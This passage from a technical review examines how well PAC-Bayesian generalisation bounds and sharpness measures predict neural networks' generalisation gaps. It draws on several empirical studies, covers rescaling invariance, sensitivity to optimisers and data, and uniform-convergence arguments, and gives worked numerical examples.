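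Most of this score comes from the noise tolerance. Removing the size of the weights from the measure lowers the score only from 0.360 to 0.346. In the worst-case version, removing it raises the score slightly, from 0.398 to 0.406.

The choice of prior matters much more. Centring it on the initial weights lowers the score from 0.360 to 0.066, even though Dziugaite and Roy found that this choice gave much tighter bounds on MNIST. Among Jiang and colleagues' networks, those that had moved further from their initial weights tended to have smaller gaps, so a KL divergence that grows with this distance worsens the ranking. The same pattern appeared among networks trained without weight decay. The two experiments used different networks and data, but they suggest that a prior can make a bound tighter while making its ranking worse.

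Uniform noise can flip the sign of small weights, which makes a network look more fragile than it is. Scaling the perturbation to each weight's size is meant to correct this. The scaling did not improve the scores for random noise, but for worst-case perturbations it raised the tolerance's score from 0.406 to 0.516, the highest of any measure and slightly above the noisy oracle's 0.487.

That tolerance is not a bound, and the corresponding bound with a prior at zero scored −0.059. The reason is easiest to see in the version with random noise. If each weight wᵢ gets noise of variance σ²wᵢ² + ε², where ε is a small constant, and the prior has the best single variance for all d weights, the KL divergence is

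KL(Q‖P) = ½ Σᵢ ln[ (ε² + (σ² + 1)‖w‖²/d) / (ε² + σ²wᵢ²) ]

The sum has one term per weight. If the noise is a tenth of each weight's size and ε is negligible, the average term adds at least 2.3 nats, so a network with a million weights has a divergence of at least 2.3 million nats. The divergence then depends largely on the number of weights. Deeper networks had more weights, but in about 95% of pairs they had smaller gaps, which explains the −0.91 for depth.

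Jiang and colleagues give this random-noise bound with a prior at zero a score of 0.284 in the full list of measures but −0.126 in the averages over five runs. The lower score fits the bound's formula better, because the depth and width correlations reported with it are almost identical to those of a simple count of weights. One of the two tables is probably mislabelled.

The spectral bound, which also comes from a PAC-Bayesian proof, has one of the lowest Ψ scores. The balanced layer norm uses no noise and has a Ψ of 0.378, higher than the standard PAC-Bayesian measure. Much of that score comes from its correction for depth. The plain product of the squared layer lengths ranks networks of equal depth in the same order, but its correlation for depth is −0.91, compared with 0.91 for the balanced layer norm, and its Ψ is only 0.117.

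### Dropout, width and the stopping rule

The standard PAC-Bayesian measure failed most clearly on dropout. Raising dropout reduced the generalisation gap in about 98% of pairs, but the measure ordered only 46% of pairs correctly. Higher dropout tended to go with larger weights, which increase the KL divergence, while noise tolerance hardly followed the change in the gap.

The poor result for width is less informative, because wider networks had smaller generalisation gaps in only about 59% of pairs and even the noisy oracle scored 0.36. By contrast, the standard measure ordered about 85% of pairs correctly when the learning rate changed.

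The results on SVHN were similar, with a score of 0.319 for the standard measure and 0.517 for the scaled worst-case tolerance. Changing the stopping rule had a larger effect. When training on CIFAR-10 stopped at a cross-entropy of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the scores for these two measures fell to 0.243 and 0.256, while the path norm's score rose to 0.345. The advantage of sharpness measures over norms in this study therefore applies to networks that fit their training data very closely.

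### Complete failures under particular changes

Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs of networks. Six of the measures were PAC-Bayesian and used random noise, either uniform or scaled. The researchers did not test the worst-case measures, which had scored highest in Jiang and colleagues' study. They again compared the measures with the generalisation gap of the ordinary network, which equalled its test error because its training error was zero.

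Every measure had a sign-error of 1 for at least one change of setting, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from a coin flip.

The results varied by setting:

- **Training-set size:** Most measures correctly predicted that more data would shrink the gap. Some measures based on layer norms failed because the weights grew faster than the division by sample size could offset, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
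- **Learning rate:** Norm-based measures did better than the PAC-Bayesian ones.
- **Width:** All the measures had a worst-case sign-error close to 1, but the gap changed so little that few comparisons survived the noise filter.
- **Depth:** Many measures failed for most changes, although a few PAC-Bayesian ones did better in some cases.

Dziugaite and colleagues report that, for width and depth, some PAC-Bayesian measures are robust for a large fraction of the changes tested, but their detailed results for depth are less encouraging. The tolerance to scaled random noise did well when depth went from three blocks to four, but failed completely from four to five. Nearly all its failures were on CIFAR-10, where no measure's average for depth was much better than chance.

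On SVHN alone, many measures had a low sign-error for at least 90% of changes. The standard PAC-Bayesian measure had a sign-error above 0.01 for only ten changes of depth, all in the widest networks, trained with low learning rates on 6,250 examples. Its sign-error was also above 0.01 for 16 changes of width, all in networks with two blocks and higher learning rates. Because these failures followed a pattern, a user could avoid them, but an average score would not have shown them.

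The PAC-Bayesian tolerance measures also helped to predict the size of the gap. The researchers fitted a straight line from each measure to the gap and judged the fit by its largest error over all settings. The tolerance measures and path norms were among the best on this test. Many measures predicted the gap better than a baseline that used no measure, so they carried some information about it, even though none ranked every change correctly.

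### How the two studies fit together

A measure can do well on average and still fail completely in the worst case. If it is always right for 68% of changes and always wrong for the other 32%, its Ψ is 0.36 and its worst sign-error is 1. Jiang and colleagues' table shows this kind of unevenness, with values of 0.71 for learning rate and −0.08 for dropout.

The studies also varied different training settings. Jiang and colleagues' standard measure did well when batch size, optimiser or weight decay varied, but Dziugaite and colleagues kept all three fixed. They also used no dropout, which two thirds of Jiang and colleagues' networks had.

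The two studies used different ranges even for the settings they both varied. Jiang and colleagues doubled the depth or width at each step, whereas Dziugaite and colleagues added as little as one block or 50 channels. Smaller steps usually change the generalisation gap less, which makes it harder to predict whether the gap will grow or shrink. For SGD with momentum, the learning rates ran from 0.01 to 0.1 in one study and from 0.001 to 0.01 in the other, so a measure could follow the gap in one range but not the other.

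In both studies, path norms and PAC-Bayesian measures of noise tolerance did well on average, and spectral measures did badly. This supports using noise tolerance to compare networks that differ in ways similar to those already tested, but not relying on it for untested changes.

### Keeping sharpness and complexity separate

Cheng and colleagues argue that earlier scores were low partly because each measure combined sharpness and complexity into one number. They trained 48 to 60 networks in each of 12 settings, defined by architecture, dataset and optimiser. They kept only the networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, which left 24 to 58 per setting. Their target was the gap in loss rather than in error rate.

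One measure of sharpness was the curvature of the training loss at the trained weights, which describes the effect of very small changes to those weights. The other was the average rise in training loss after adding noise to each weight, with a standard deviation of half that weight's magnitude.

They compared two measures of complexity, the weight norm and a function norm. To compute the function norm, they ran every network on the same reference images, subtracted each image's average output score and measured the size of what remained. Rescaling a network's layers can change its weight norm while leaving its outputs, and therefore its function norm, unchanged.

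The table gives the Pareto contradiction rate, which is the share of eligible pairs in which the network with lower sharpness and lower complexity had the larger gap. "BN" stands for batch normalisation. The last four rows pool networks from several settings.

| Networks | Weight norm, curvature | Weight norm, large noise | Function norm, curvature | Function norm, large noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
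| ResNet18, SGD | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| ResNet18 without BN, SGD | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 without BN, SGD | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| ResNet18, AdamW | 28.9% | 10.1% | 44.1% | 3.6% |
| WideResNet, SGD | 2.4% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| WideResNet without BN, SGD | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
| Pooled: four CIFAR-10 settings, SGD | 65.6% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Pooled: eight CIFAR-10 settings, SGD and AdamW | 64.6% | 27.0% | 11.5% | 6.6% |
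| Pooled: three settings with BN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 8.5% | 9.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Pooled: six settings, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 41.0% | 30.7% | 2.2% | 2.7% |

For ResNet18 without batch normalisation, measuring sharpness with large noise instead of curvature cut the contradiction rate from 49.5% to 3.4%. With batch normalisation, the change made almost no difference for networks trained with SGD but cut the rate from 28.9% to 10.1% for those trained with the AdamW optimiser. The scale of the noise usually mattered much more than the choice between average and worst-direction sharpness.

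This favours the PAC-Bayesian measure of sharpness, because the bound averages training loss over noise of a definite size. An approximation that uses only curvature could lose information that the comparison depends on.

### What the low rates leave out

A contradiction rate covers only the pairs of networks that sharpness and complexity place in the same order. For the 58 ResNet18 networks without batch normalisation, sharpness alone, measured under large noise, misordered 19.1% of all pairs, and the weight norm alone misordered 36.4%. With a contradiction rate of 3.4%, these figures imply that the two measures agreed on only about 48% of pairs. Sharpness correctly ordered about two thirds of the remaining 52%.

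A single bound has to rank those remaining pairs too, and the contradiction rate gives no information about how well it does so.

Any formula that increases with both numbers has the same contradiction rate, so the low rates don't show that combining the numbers loses information. The 3.4% figure also isn't directly comparable with the Ψ of 0.360 in Jiang and colleagues' study. In the ResNet18 example, sharpness alone has a Kendall's tau of about 0.62, so a single number can score well above 0.360 on these networks. The different measures and networks may account for much of the apparent improvement.

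Cheng and colleagues' result therefore supports the two components of a PAC-Bayesian bound more than the bound itself. Their versions of the components also do not fit together in one formula, because they scale the noise to the size of each weight, while the weight norm comes from a KL divergence that assumes equal noise on every weight.

### The size of the weights or the size of the outputs

In the pooled comparisons, the function norm is much more reliable than the weight norm. With large noise and four CIFAR-10 settings, the contradiction rate is 2.1% for the function norm and 29.9% for the weight norm. A linear fit on sharpness and the function norm accounts for 88% of the variation in the gap, compared with 17% for sharpness and the weight norm. Weight norms can be hard to compare between architectures because networks with weights of very different sizes may compute similar functions.

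Part of this advantage may come from the choice of loss. If the loss is cross-entropy, as is usual for such networks, doubling all the output scores raises the loss on confident mistakes and doubles the function norm, but leaves the predicted classes and the error rate unchanged. The result might therefore be weaker for the error rate, which most PAC-Bayesian bounds cover. Pooling CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 is another complication, because networks with 100 output scores per image tend to have larger function norms than networks with ten.

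The function norm is also linked to PAC-Bayesian theory because, under simplifying assumptions, its square is proportional to a KL divergence between distributions over the network's outputs on the reference images. This output divergence is never larger than the KL divergence between the corresponding distributions over weights. However, it cannot simply replace the weight divergence in a bound, because two networks may agree on the reference images and differ elsewhere.

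WideResNets without batch normalisation are the main exception. Their lowest contradiction rate across the 16 combinations tested was 27.7%, barely better than the function norm alone, which misordered 29.1% of all pairs. The same architecture with batch normalisation had rates as low as 1.5%. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements would help or whether a third factor is missing.

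### Corrupted images

Nakai and colleagues asked whether measures computed on clean images also predict performance under covariate shift, where the input images change but the task does not. A standard PAC-Bayesian bound gives no guarantee under such a shift. The team trained three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted and perturbed versions of its images.

Many sharpness measures, a group that includes the PAC-Bayesian measures, correlated positively with the generalisation gap on both clean and altered images. The correlations were generally weaker when the target was the drop from clean to altered test accuracy, which leaves out training accuracy. Reliability also depended on the setting. For one architecture on corrupted images, many measures did no better than chance, on average, when the learning rate changed, but more were reliable when weight decay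 changed.

Nakai and colleagues then used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 groups. They scored each choice from 0, for the network with the smallest gap on the altered images, to 1, for the network with the largest. A sharpness measure scaled to the size of the weights had the lowest average score, 0.132, compared with 0.178 for accuracy on clean validation images and 0.394 for a random choice. The 95% interval was 0.084 to 0.188 for the sharpness measure and 0.111 to 0.255 for validation accuracy, so the two overlapped. The sharpness measure was therefore useful for choosing a network with a small gap, but the experiment does not establish that it is better than validation accuracy.

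## Changes that move the bound but barely move the loss

A bound can fail to follow measured loss because it depends on something that hardly affects the network's predictions. The clearest case is a change to the weights that changes the bound but leaves every prediction unchanged.

### Rescaling the layers

A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so tripling its input triples its output. The network's outputs therefore stay the same if all the weights into a layer of ReLU units are multiplied by 3 and all the weights out of it are divided by 3.

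Suppose a network has two layers of weights, each with a squared norm of 200, and the prior is centred on zero with a noise standard deviation of 0.2. The KL divergence is 400/0.08, or 5,000 nats. Rescaling one layer's weights by 3 and the other's by 1/3 changes the squared norms to 1,800 and about 22, which raises the divergence to about 22,800 nats. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the complexity term of the square-root form rises from 20.4 to 43.6 percentage points.

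The ordinary network's held-out error stays the same, but the randomised network's rises because noise of 0.2 is now three times as large relative to the weights in the shrunken layer. If the curvature of 1.5 from the earlier example is split equally between the layers, the noisy training error rises from 3.0% to about 13.7%, and the bound rises from 23.4% to about 57%. Some of the bound's increase is justified, because the randomised network has become worse. Choosing a better single noise level for all the weights lowers the bound only to about 56%.

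Scaling the noise along with the weights would also leave the randomised network's predictions unchanged. But the noise would no longer match the prior's, which would add about 2.9 nats to the KL term for each weight in the enlarged layer and 0.65 nats for each weight in the shrunken one. With 100,000 weights per layer, the increase is about 355,000 nats, which makes the bound vacuous.

### Removing the freedom to rescale

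The same freedom to rescale hidden units can also lower the bound. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) gives each hidden unit its own scaling factor and uses an algorithm to find the factors that minimise the KL divergence. The analyst can do this after training because a PAC-Bayesian bound holds for every posterior at once. The rescaling does not change the randomised network's predictions, so the training loss in the bound stays the same. In the two-layer example, the search would bring the divergence back to 5,000 nats or less.

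For a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the divergence is a strictly convex function of the logarithms of the factors, so only one set of factors minimises it. The algorithm updates one unit at a time with an exact formula and converges to that set from any starting point.

Rouchouse and colleagues tested the method on fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights, and on a CIFAR-10 convolutional network with about 5.2 million weights and 86% test accuracy. The divergence typically fell to about a quarter of its original value and the bound to about half, and some vacuous bounds became non-vacuous.

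Part of the MNIST gain probably comes from correcting a mismatch between the prior's noise of 1 and the posterior's noise of 0.03, which adds about 3 nats per weight to the KL divergence. In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit has 784 incoming weights and 10 outgoing ones. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing ones by 10 raises the incoming noise to 0.3. Each incoming weight then contributes about 0.75 nats and each outgoing weight about 5.3. The unit's total falls from about 2,390 to 640 nats, close to the fourfold drop in the experiments. The gain might have been smaller if the prior's noise had been better chosen.

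These experiments measured how tight the bounds were. They did not test whether rescaling helps a bound rank networks by their loss.

Optimising the scaling factors leaves some redundancy. A more complete solution is to compute the divergence between distributions over quantities that rescaling cannot change. For ReLU networks, these quantities are the products of the weights along each path from input to output, together with the signs of the weights. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that the resulting bound is valid and never looser than the one with optimised factors. But the divergence is impractical to compute for real networks, because a product of Gaussian weights is not Gaussian and different paths share weights.

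Two papers generalise the idea by treating all weight settings that a symmetry makes equivalent as a single point. *PAC–Bayes Bounds on Quotient Parameter Spaces* (2026) applies this to the bound. The average losses stay the same, but the divergence no longer counts differences in how the prior and posterior spread probability among equivalent settings. Miyagawa's *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) does the same for flatness.

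An earlier remedy scales the prior and posterior together. In *Scale-invariant Bayesian Neural Networks with Connectivity Tangent Kernel*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) train a network on part of the data, centre the prior on its weights and give each weight noise in proportion to its size. Rescaling a layer then changes both distributions in the same way, so the divergence between them doesn't change. Kim and colleagues point out that some previous work made only the sharpness measure invariant to rescaling and left other scale-dependent terms in the bound. Their method needs a prior learned from data, so a low bound may mainly show that the prior was already good.

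A bound that is unaffected by rescaling can still rank networks poorly. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* explains that the margin bound of Neyshabur and colleagues depends on the product of the layers' squared spectral norms and on the ratio of two norms within each layer. Multiplying one layer by 3 and dividing another by 3 changes neither the product nor the ratios. Yet a convolutional version of that bound had one of the lowest scores in the study by Jiang and colleagues.

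### Wider networks and larger batches

Rescaling can change a bound without changing the network's predictions, and ordinary design choices can also change a bound much more than they change the loss. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, varying the layer's width and the batch size. For the network without noise, they computed a margin bound by Felix Biggs and Benjamin Guedj and their own bound, which uses smoothness to limit how much removing the noise can increase the loss.

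They fitted a power law to each quantity, averaged over three random seeds. The table gives the exponents.

| Quantity | Width, learning rate 0.01 | Width, learning rate 0.05 | Batch size, learning rate 0.01 | Batch size, learning rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin bound | 0.759 | 0.457 | −0.136 | −0.237 |
| Smoothness-based bound | 0.274 | 0.378 | 0.078 | −0.152 |
| Test error | −0.045 | −0.107 | −0.026 | −0.024 |

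At these rates, a tenfold increase in width would multiply the margin bound by 5.7 or 2.9, depending on the learning rate, and the smoothness-based bound by 1.9 or 2.4. Test error would fall by 10% or 22% of its value. Both bounds would rise while the error falls, and they would change by much more than the error does.

The margin bound's formula partly explains this, because its complexity term before the final relative-entropy step grows in proportion to the width if the margin, the largest output weight and the distance from the initial weights stay fixed. Training can offset some of that growth, for instance by producing smaller output weights in wider networks.

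To see what drives the smoothness-based bound, the researchers fixed the noise level and the steepness of the loss across widths. The full bound then grew with width with an exponent of 0.293. The term that combines flatness with weight size had an exponent of 0.232, which fell to 0.110 without weight size. The rest of the bound grew faster, with an exponent of 0.378. So the flatness measures, which the researchers estimate from data, depend less on width than the other parts of the bound.

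Batch size had a smaller effect. At a learning rate of 0.01, the two bounds moved in opposite directions as batches grew, while test error hardly changed. Lemire Paquin and colleagues suggest that larger batches may have produced less flat networks, which their bound penalises. At the higher learning rate both bounds fell, but most of the drop in the smoothness-based bound came between batch sizes of 200 and 500, and its exponent from 500 to 2,000 was only 0.009.

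Both bounds are vacuous at the real sample size, so these exponents do not describe usable guarantees. The batch-size comparison assumes 6 billion examples and the width comparison assumes 100 billion. The best noise level and margin depend on the amount of data, so the exponents might be different at a sample size where the bounds only just become non-vacuous.

### Optimisers and learning rates

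Zhang and Louis tested many generalisation measures for fragility, their term for large changes in a measure after small changes in training that barely affect performance. Their standard PAC-Bayesian measure is the one described earlier, with a prior centred on zero and the same noise on every weight.

In one experiment, researchers trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. At a learning rate of 0.01, they used either SGD with momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, or Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. As the training set grew, the PAC-Bayesian measures followed nearly straight lines with SGD but curves with Adam. The choice of optimiser made little difference to test error. Raising Adam's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 also reversed the order of the standard measure and a version with scaled noise,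 with no matching change in accuracy.

Switching from Adam to SGD raised the measure's overall level by different amounts in different experiments. On a two-class version of FashionMNIST with 10,000 training images, the standard measure was about 3.6 with Adam and between 12 and 13 with SGD at the same learning rate. Because the measure is a square root, the quantity inside it differed by a factor of about twelve. In a separate comparison on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the switch raised the measure only slightly.

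A broader test covered two datasets, three architectures, seven learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, both optimisers, two stopping rules and eight seeds. The table shows how much each measure typically differed between two networks that had the same architecture and dataset and test errors within one percentage point of each other.

| Measure | Typical factor between two networks |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1.00 |
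| Scaled noise, prior at zero | 1.09 |
| Scaled noise, prior at initial weights | 1.11 |
| Scaled noise, tolerance only | 1.3 |
| Uniform noise, tolerance only | 1.5 |
| Uniform noise, prior at zero (standard measure) | 1.7 |
| Uniform noise, prior at initial weights | 2.6 |
| Distance from initial weights | 4.1 |

If the complexity term of a real bound varied by a factor of 1.7, it might be 20 percentage points for one network and 34 for another with almost the same test error. Differences between random seeds explain little of this spread for the standard measure.

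As in the study by Jiang and colleagues, centring the prior on the initial weights makes the bound follow the measured loss less closely, because the distance from those weights varies a lot with the training settings. The measures with scaled noise and a full complexity term seem to follow the loss far better, but mainly because they depend heavily on the number of weights, which training does not change.

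Some of the most dramatic results in the study concern the path norm, which is not a PAC-Bayesian measure. For ResNet-50 on small FashionMNIST training sets, the path norm was around 100,000 with SGD but around 0.1 with Adam at the same learning rate. No PAC-Bayesian measure in the optimiser comparisons changed nearly as much, so the path-norm results are weak evidence of how fragile PAC-Bayesian bounds are.

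### Drift after the training error reaches zero

A measure can also keep changing after the network classifies every training image correctly. Zhang and Louis tracked ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST well beyond that point. The standard measure and the version with a prior at the initial weights kept growing slowly with Adam but stayed level with SGD. The size of the weights and their distance from the initial values followed the same pattern, while test error remained fairly steady under both optimisers.

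A plausible cause is the cross-entropy loss. Once a network predicts every label correctly, it can still lower its cross-entropy by making its output scores larger, which increases its confidence without changing the predicted classes. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam amplifies this growth and SGD with momentum restrains it. If this growth is the cause, training the same network for longer could change its bound while leaving its predictions nearly the same. Jiang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by stopping training at the same cross-entropy for every network.

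### Inflating the weights on purpose

Changing the optimiser may alter a network's predictions even if its test error stays the same. To rule this out, Zhang and Louis used networks whose layers normalise their outputs, so that multiplying all the trained weights by a constant c does not change the predictions. This scaling makes the gradient c times smaller, and a step must be c times longer to have the same effect on the larger weights, so the learning rate must grow by a factor of c².

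"An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning" proves that, for networks with normalisation layers, training with a constant learning rate and constant weight decay produces the same function at every step as training with an exponentially growing learning rate and adjusted weight decay. Under the second schedule, the weights after t steps are gᵗ times as large, where g is slightly above 1. With g = 1.0005, they are about 148 times as large after 10,000 steps. At a fixed noise level and with a prior at zero, the KL divergence is then about 22,000 times as large.

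In an experiment on MNIST, increasing the growth factor raised the PAC-Bayesian measures by many orders of magnitude, while test error stayed close to 10%. The result was similar with and without weight decay.

The size of this rise is surprising, because the measures use the largest noise the network tolerates, and a network with weights 148 times as large should tolerate 148 times as much noise. The ratio of weight size to noise would then stay the same, and so would most of the standard measure. One possible explanation is that the researchers froze the output layer. Its weights do not grow with the others, so noise that the enlarged layers could tolerate would be too large for it. An upper limit on the noise levels searched would have a similar effect.

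Adjusting the noise to fit each network, as Dziugaite and Roy did, should therefore cancel the effect of scaling up all the weights by the same factor. It does not cancel the effect of the two-layer rescaling described earlier, where one layer grows and the other shrinks, unless the noise can differ between layers in both the prior and the posterior.

### Whether a bound should respond to the optimiser

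Zhang and Louis acknowledge an objection to their approach. The optimiser, learning rate and batch size influence which network training finds, and some networks generalise better than others. A measure that ignored these settings would miss differences that matter to engineers.

They reply that a measure should respond when a change in training meaningfully alters the learned function. They object to measures that move when only the scale of the weights changes, or when test error and predictions stay essentially fixed. They therefore recommend comparing optimisers at matched points, such as when each network first reaches 100% training accuracy, or using a change that provably leaves the function unchanged.

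This reply is convincing for rescaling and weight inflation, because they leave the ordinary network's predictions unchanged. It is weaker for changes of optimiser, because two networks with 8% test error could give different predictions on as many as 16% of the test images, and a bound may reasonably assign them different values. The standard measure's sensitivity to the learning rate can also be useful, as in the study by Jiang and colleagues. Recording how often two networks give the same prediction, as well as each one's accuracy, would help to separate useful sensitivity from drift in the weights.

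## Changes in the data that the bound can miss

When the task gets harder or the training set grows, held-out loss can change a great deal while the bound barely changes or moves in the wrong direction.

### Swapping the dataset

Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with identical settings, using training sets of increasing size. Test error was clearly lowest on MNIST and highest on CIFAR-10, and it fell fastest with extra data on MNIST and slowest on CIFAR-10. Yet the standard PAC-Bayesian measure, with a prior centred at zero and equal noise on every weight, took nearly the same values for all three datasets, and its curves against training set size had almost the same slope. This happened with both Adam and SGD.

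Apart from a small logarithmic term, the measure equals ‖w‖/(2σ√n), where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and σ is the amount of noise the weights tolerate. The labels can affect the measure only through the ratio ‖w‖/σ, which describes how robustly a network fits its training images. A network can fit hard images about as robustly as easy ones. Adding the training error back would not help much, because σ is chosen so that the training error under that noise is about 10% on every dataset.

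The random initial weights probably hide some of the difference too, because with a prior centred at zero, the measure includes their full length. Suppose their squared length is 10,000, and training moves the weights by 20 on an easy dataset and by 40 on a hard one, at right angles to the initial weights. The squared lengths of the trained weights are then 10,400 and 11,600. At equal noise, the measure is less than 6% higher for the hard dataset, although the weights moved twice as far.

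### Corrupting the labels

Zhang and Louis also replaced a growing share of the labels in a two-class version of FashionMNIST with random ones, using 10,000 training images. With entirely random labels, no classifier can beat an error of 50% on new images. The standard measure responded differently depending on the training settings:

| Optimiser and learning rate | Standard measure as label noise increases |
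|---|---|
| Adam, 0.01 | Rises steadily from about 3.6 to more than 4.7 |
| Adam, 0.001 | Shallow U-shape around 8 |
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | Almost flat, between 12 and 13 |

Only the first row shows the expected trend, and even there, corrupting the labels raised the measure by about a third, while lowering Adam's learning rate roughly doubled it. The version with a prior at the initial weights rose much more steeply under Adam but only mildly under SGD. The steep rise under Adam fits the explanation about initial weights.

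Other weight-based bounds have followed such changes better. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) reviews experiments by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues and by Arindam Banerjee and colleagues in which PAC-Bayesian bounds rose with label noise and fell with more data. Dziugaite and Roy's optimised bound was also much higher for random labels. So the failure depends on the particular measure and training setting, and using weights does not by itself cause it.

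### Bounds that grow with more data

More training data normally lowers held-out loss. Dividing by the number of examples should make a bound fall too, but the KL divergence may grow at the same time. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how fast this happens. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. They then computed two bounds based on spectral norms, the PAC-Bayesian margin bound of Neyshabur and colleagues and a bound by Peter Bartlett and colleagues from a different branch of learning theory.

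The table gives the approximate power of n with which each quantity changed. A positive number means that the quantity grew with more data.

| Network | Bounds | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers of 1,024 units, batch size 1 | 0.68 | −0.43 |
| Batch size 32 | −0.23 | −0.44 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | −0.066 | −0.35 |

In the first row, four times as much data multiplied the bounds by about 2.6 and cut the test error by 45%. The bounds rose mainly because the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, which outweighed the division by √n. With larger batches, the bounds fell as n increased, but with an exponent only about half that of the error.

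With batch size 1, the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4. This also affects ordinary PAC-Bayesian bounds. At a fixed noise level, the KL divergence would grow as n^0.8, so the square-root complexity term would shrink only as n^−0.1. Such a bound would fall with more data, but far too slowly, since four times as much data would lower the complexity term by 13%.

Much of the extra distance seems to have no effect on performance. Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same initial weights on different samples. The distance between the networks grew about as fast as their distance from those initial weights, but every network on the straight line between them had the same test error. Training on the same examples in a different order produced similar growth. The learned priors described earlier may have avoided part of this problem, because the two networks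 in that case began training with the same examples in the same order.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) considers a simpler explanation for the growing bounds, that networks have unusual margins only near their training examples, but finds no strong evidence for it.

### Why the failure may run deeper

Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, which bounds the difference between training and population loss for every network in a set at once. They show that this technique can fail even if the set contains only networks that training would produce, all of which generalise well.

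Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine its label, and a much larger number D of noise coordinates, which are Gaussian and unrelated to the label. One pass of gradient descent from zero adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of −1 or +1. The result is as follows:

1. On any input, the signal contributes 4 to the score of the correct class.
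2. On a new input, the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D). If D is 1,000 times n, this is about 1, so the signal nearly always wins.
3. On a training input, the classifier has memorised the noise, which contributes about 32 more. The total score is about 36.
4. If we reverse the sign of a training input's noise and keep its label, the noise contributes about −32. The total is −28, and the classifier gets the input wrong.

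Reversing the noise in the whole training set therefore gives a dataset on which the classifier makes only mistakes. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so this reversed dataset is as probable as the original. A limit that covers typical datasets and the classifiers trained on them must also cover this classifier paired with the reversed dataset. The classifier's population loss is near 0 and its loss on the reversed dataset is 1, so the limit must be close to 1.

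In the same example, the squared length of the trained weights is about 36n. With a prior centred at zero and fixed noise, the KL divergence therefore grows in proportion to n, the number of examples, so the divergence per example does not fall as n grows.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units, which they trained to separate points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell roughly as n^−0.5. But when they moved each training point to the nearest position on the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point.

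### Which PAC-Bayesian bounds the argument reaches

The argument covers PAC-Bayesian bounds converted into guarantees for the single trained network. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that the margin method of Neyshabur and colleagues must give a bound close to 1 in the linear example. For bounds that add the effect of the noise on training and population loss, they prove only a minimum of about 0.22, which is far above the true loss but not vacuous.

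They do not prove a similar result for the ordinary bound on the randomised network. They suggest that adding noise or compressing a network may give better bounds by suppressing the memorised part of the weights. Their results also do not rule out good bounds for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

One reply, *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019), uses this idea to bound the original classifier's loss. It compares the trained classifier with a surrogate, such as a version with the noise removed. The surrogate may fit the training data less well, but it belongs to a class where uniform convergence works, so its loss can be used to bound the original's. This succeeds in an example from Nagarajan and Kolter. Uniform convergence therefore remains usable, but applying it to a real network this way requires a good surrogate, and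 nobody knows in advance which part of a trained network's weights is noise.

Valle-Pérez and Louis reply differently. They say the argument concerns two-sided bounds, which must also rule out a training loss far above the population loss. A bound that covers only networks with no training errors needs to rule out only a training loss far below the population loss. The reversed dataset is then irrelevant, because the classifier does not fit it.

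### Why most measures still pass the sample-size test

Dziugaite and colleagues found that most measures correctly predicted the effect of more data. This is compatible with Nagarajan and Kolter's results because the sign-error does not measure how fast a measure falls, so a measure that fell as n^−0.066 while the error fell as n^−0.35 would get a perfect score.

Dziugaite and colleagues also trained different networks. Theirs were convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, whereas the bounds that grew with more data came from fully connected networks trained on MNIST with a batch size of 1. When the batch size was 32, the spectral bounds on MNIST also fell with more data. A bound therefore often changes in the right direction, but its rate of change is much less reliable.

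### A bound based on functions

Many weight settings make a network compute the same function, so Valle-Pérez and Louis put the prior and posterior on functions rather than weights. The prior probability of a function is the chance that a network with random weights computes it.

Their bound depends on the marginal likelihood P(S), the prior probability that a random network gives the correct label to every example in the training set S. The posterior is the prior restricted to the functions that do so. For two-class problems that some function in the prior can solve without error, the bound on a function h drawn from this posterior is

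−ln(1 − R(h)) < [ ln(1/P(S)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ] / (n − 1)

Here δ has its usual meaning, and γ is the permitted probability of an unlucky draw of h.

Suppose n is 10,000, δ and γ are both 0.05, and a random network fits all the labels with probability e^−1,000. The numerator is 1,000 + 9.2 + 3.0 + 3.0 = 1,015.2, so the right-hand side is 0.1015. The population error is then below 1 − e^−0.1015, or 9.7%.

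Random labels give a very different bound of 50.1%, almost exactly the error rate of guessing. Any function assigns exactly one set of labels to the 10,000 inputs, so the probabilities of all 2^10,000 possible sets add up to 1. The average probability of a set is therefore 2^−10,000, which makes ln(1/P(S)) about 6,931. The calculation involves no training run, so an optimiser cannot obscure the difference between real and random labels.

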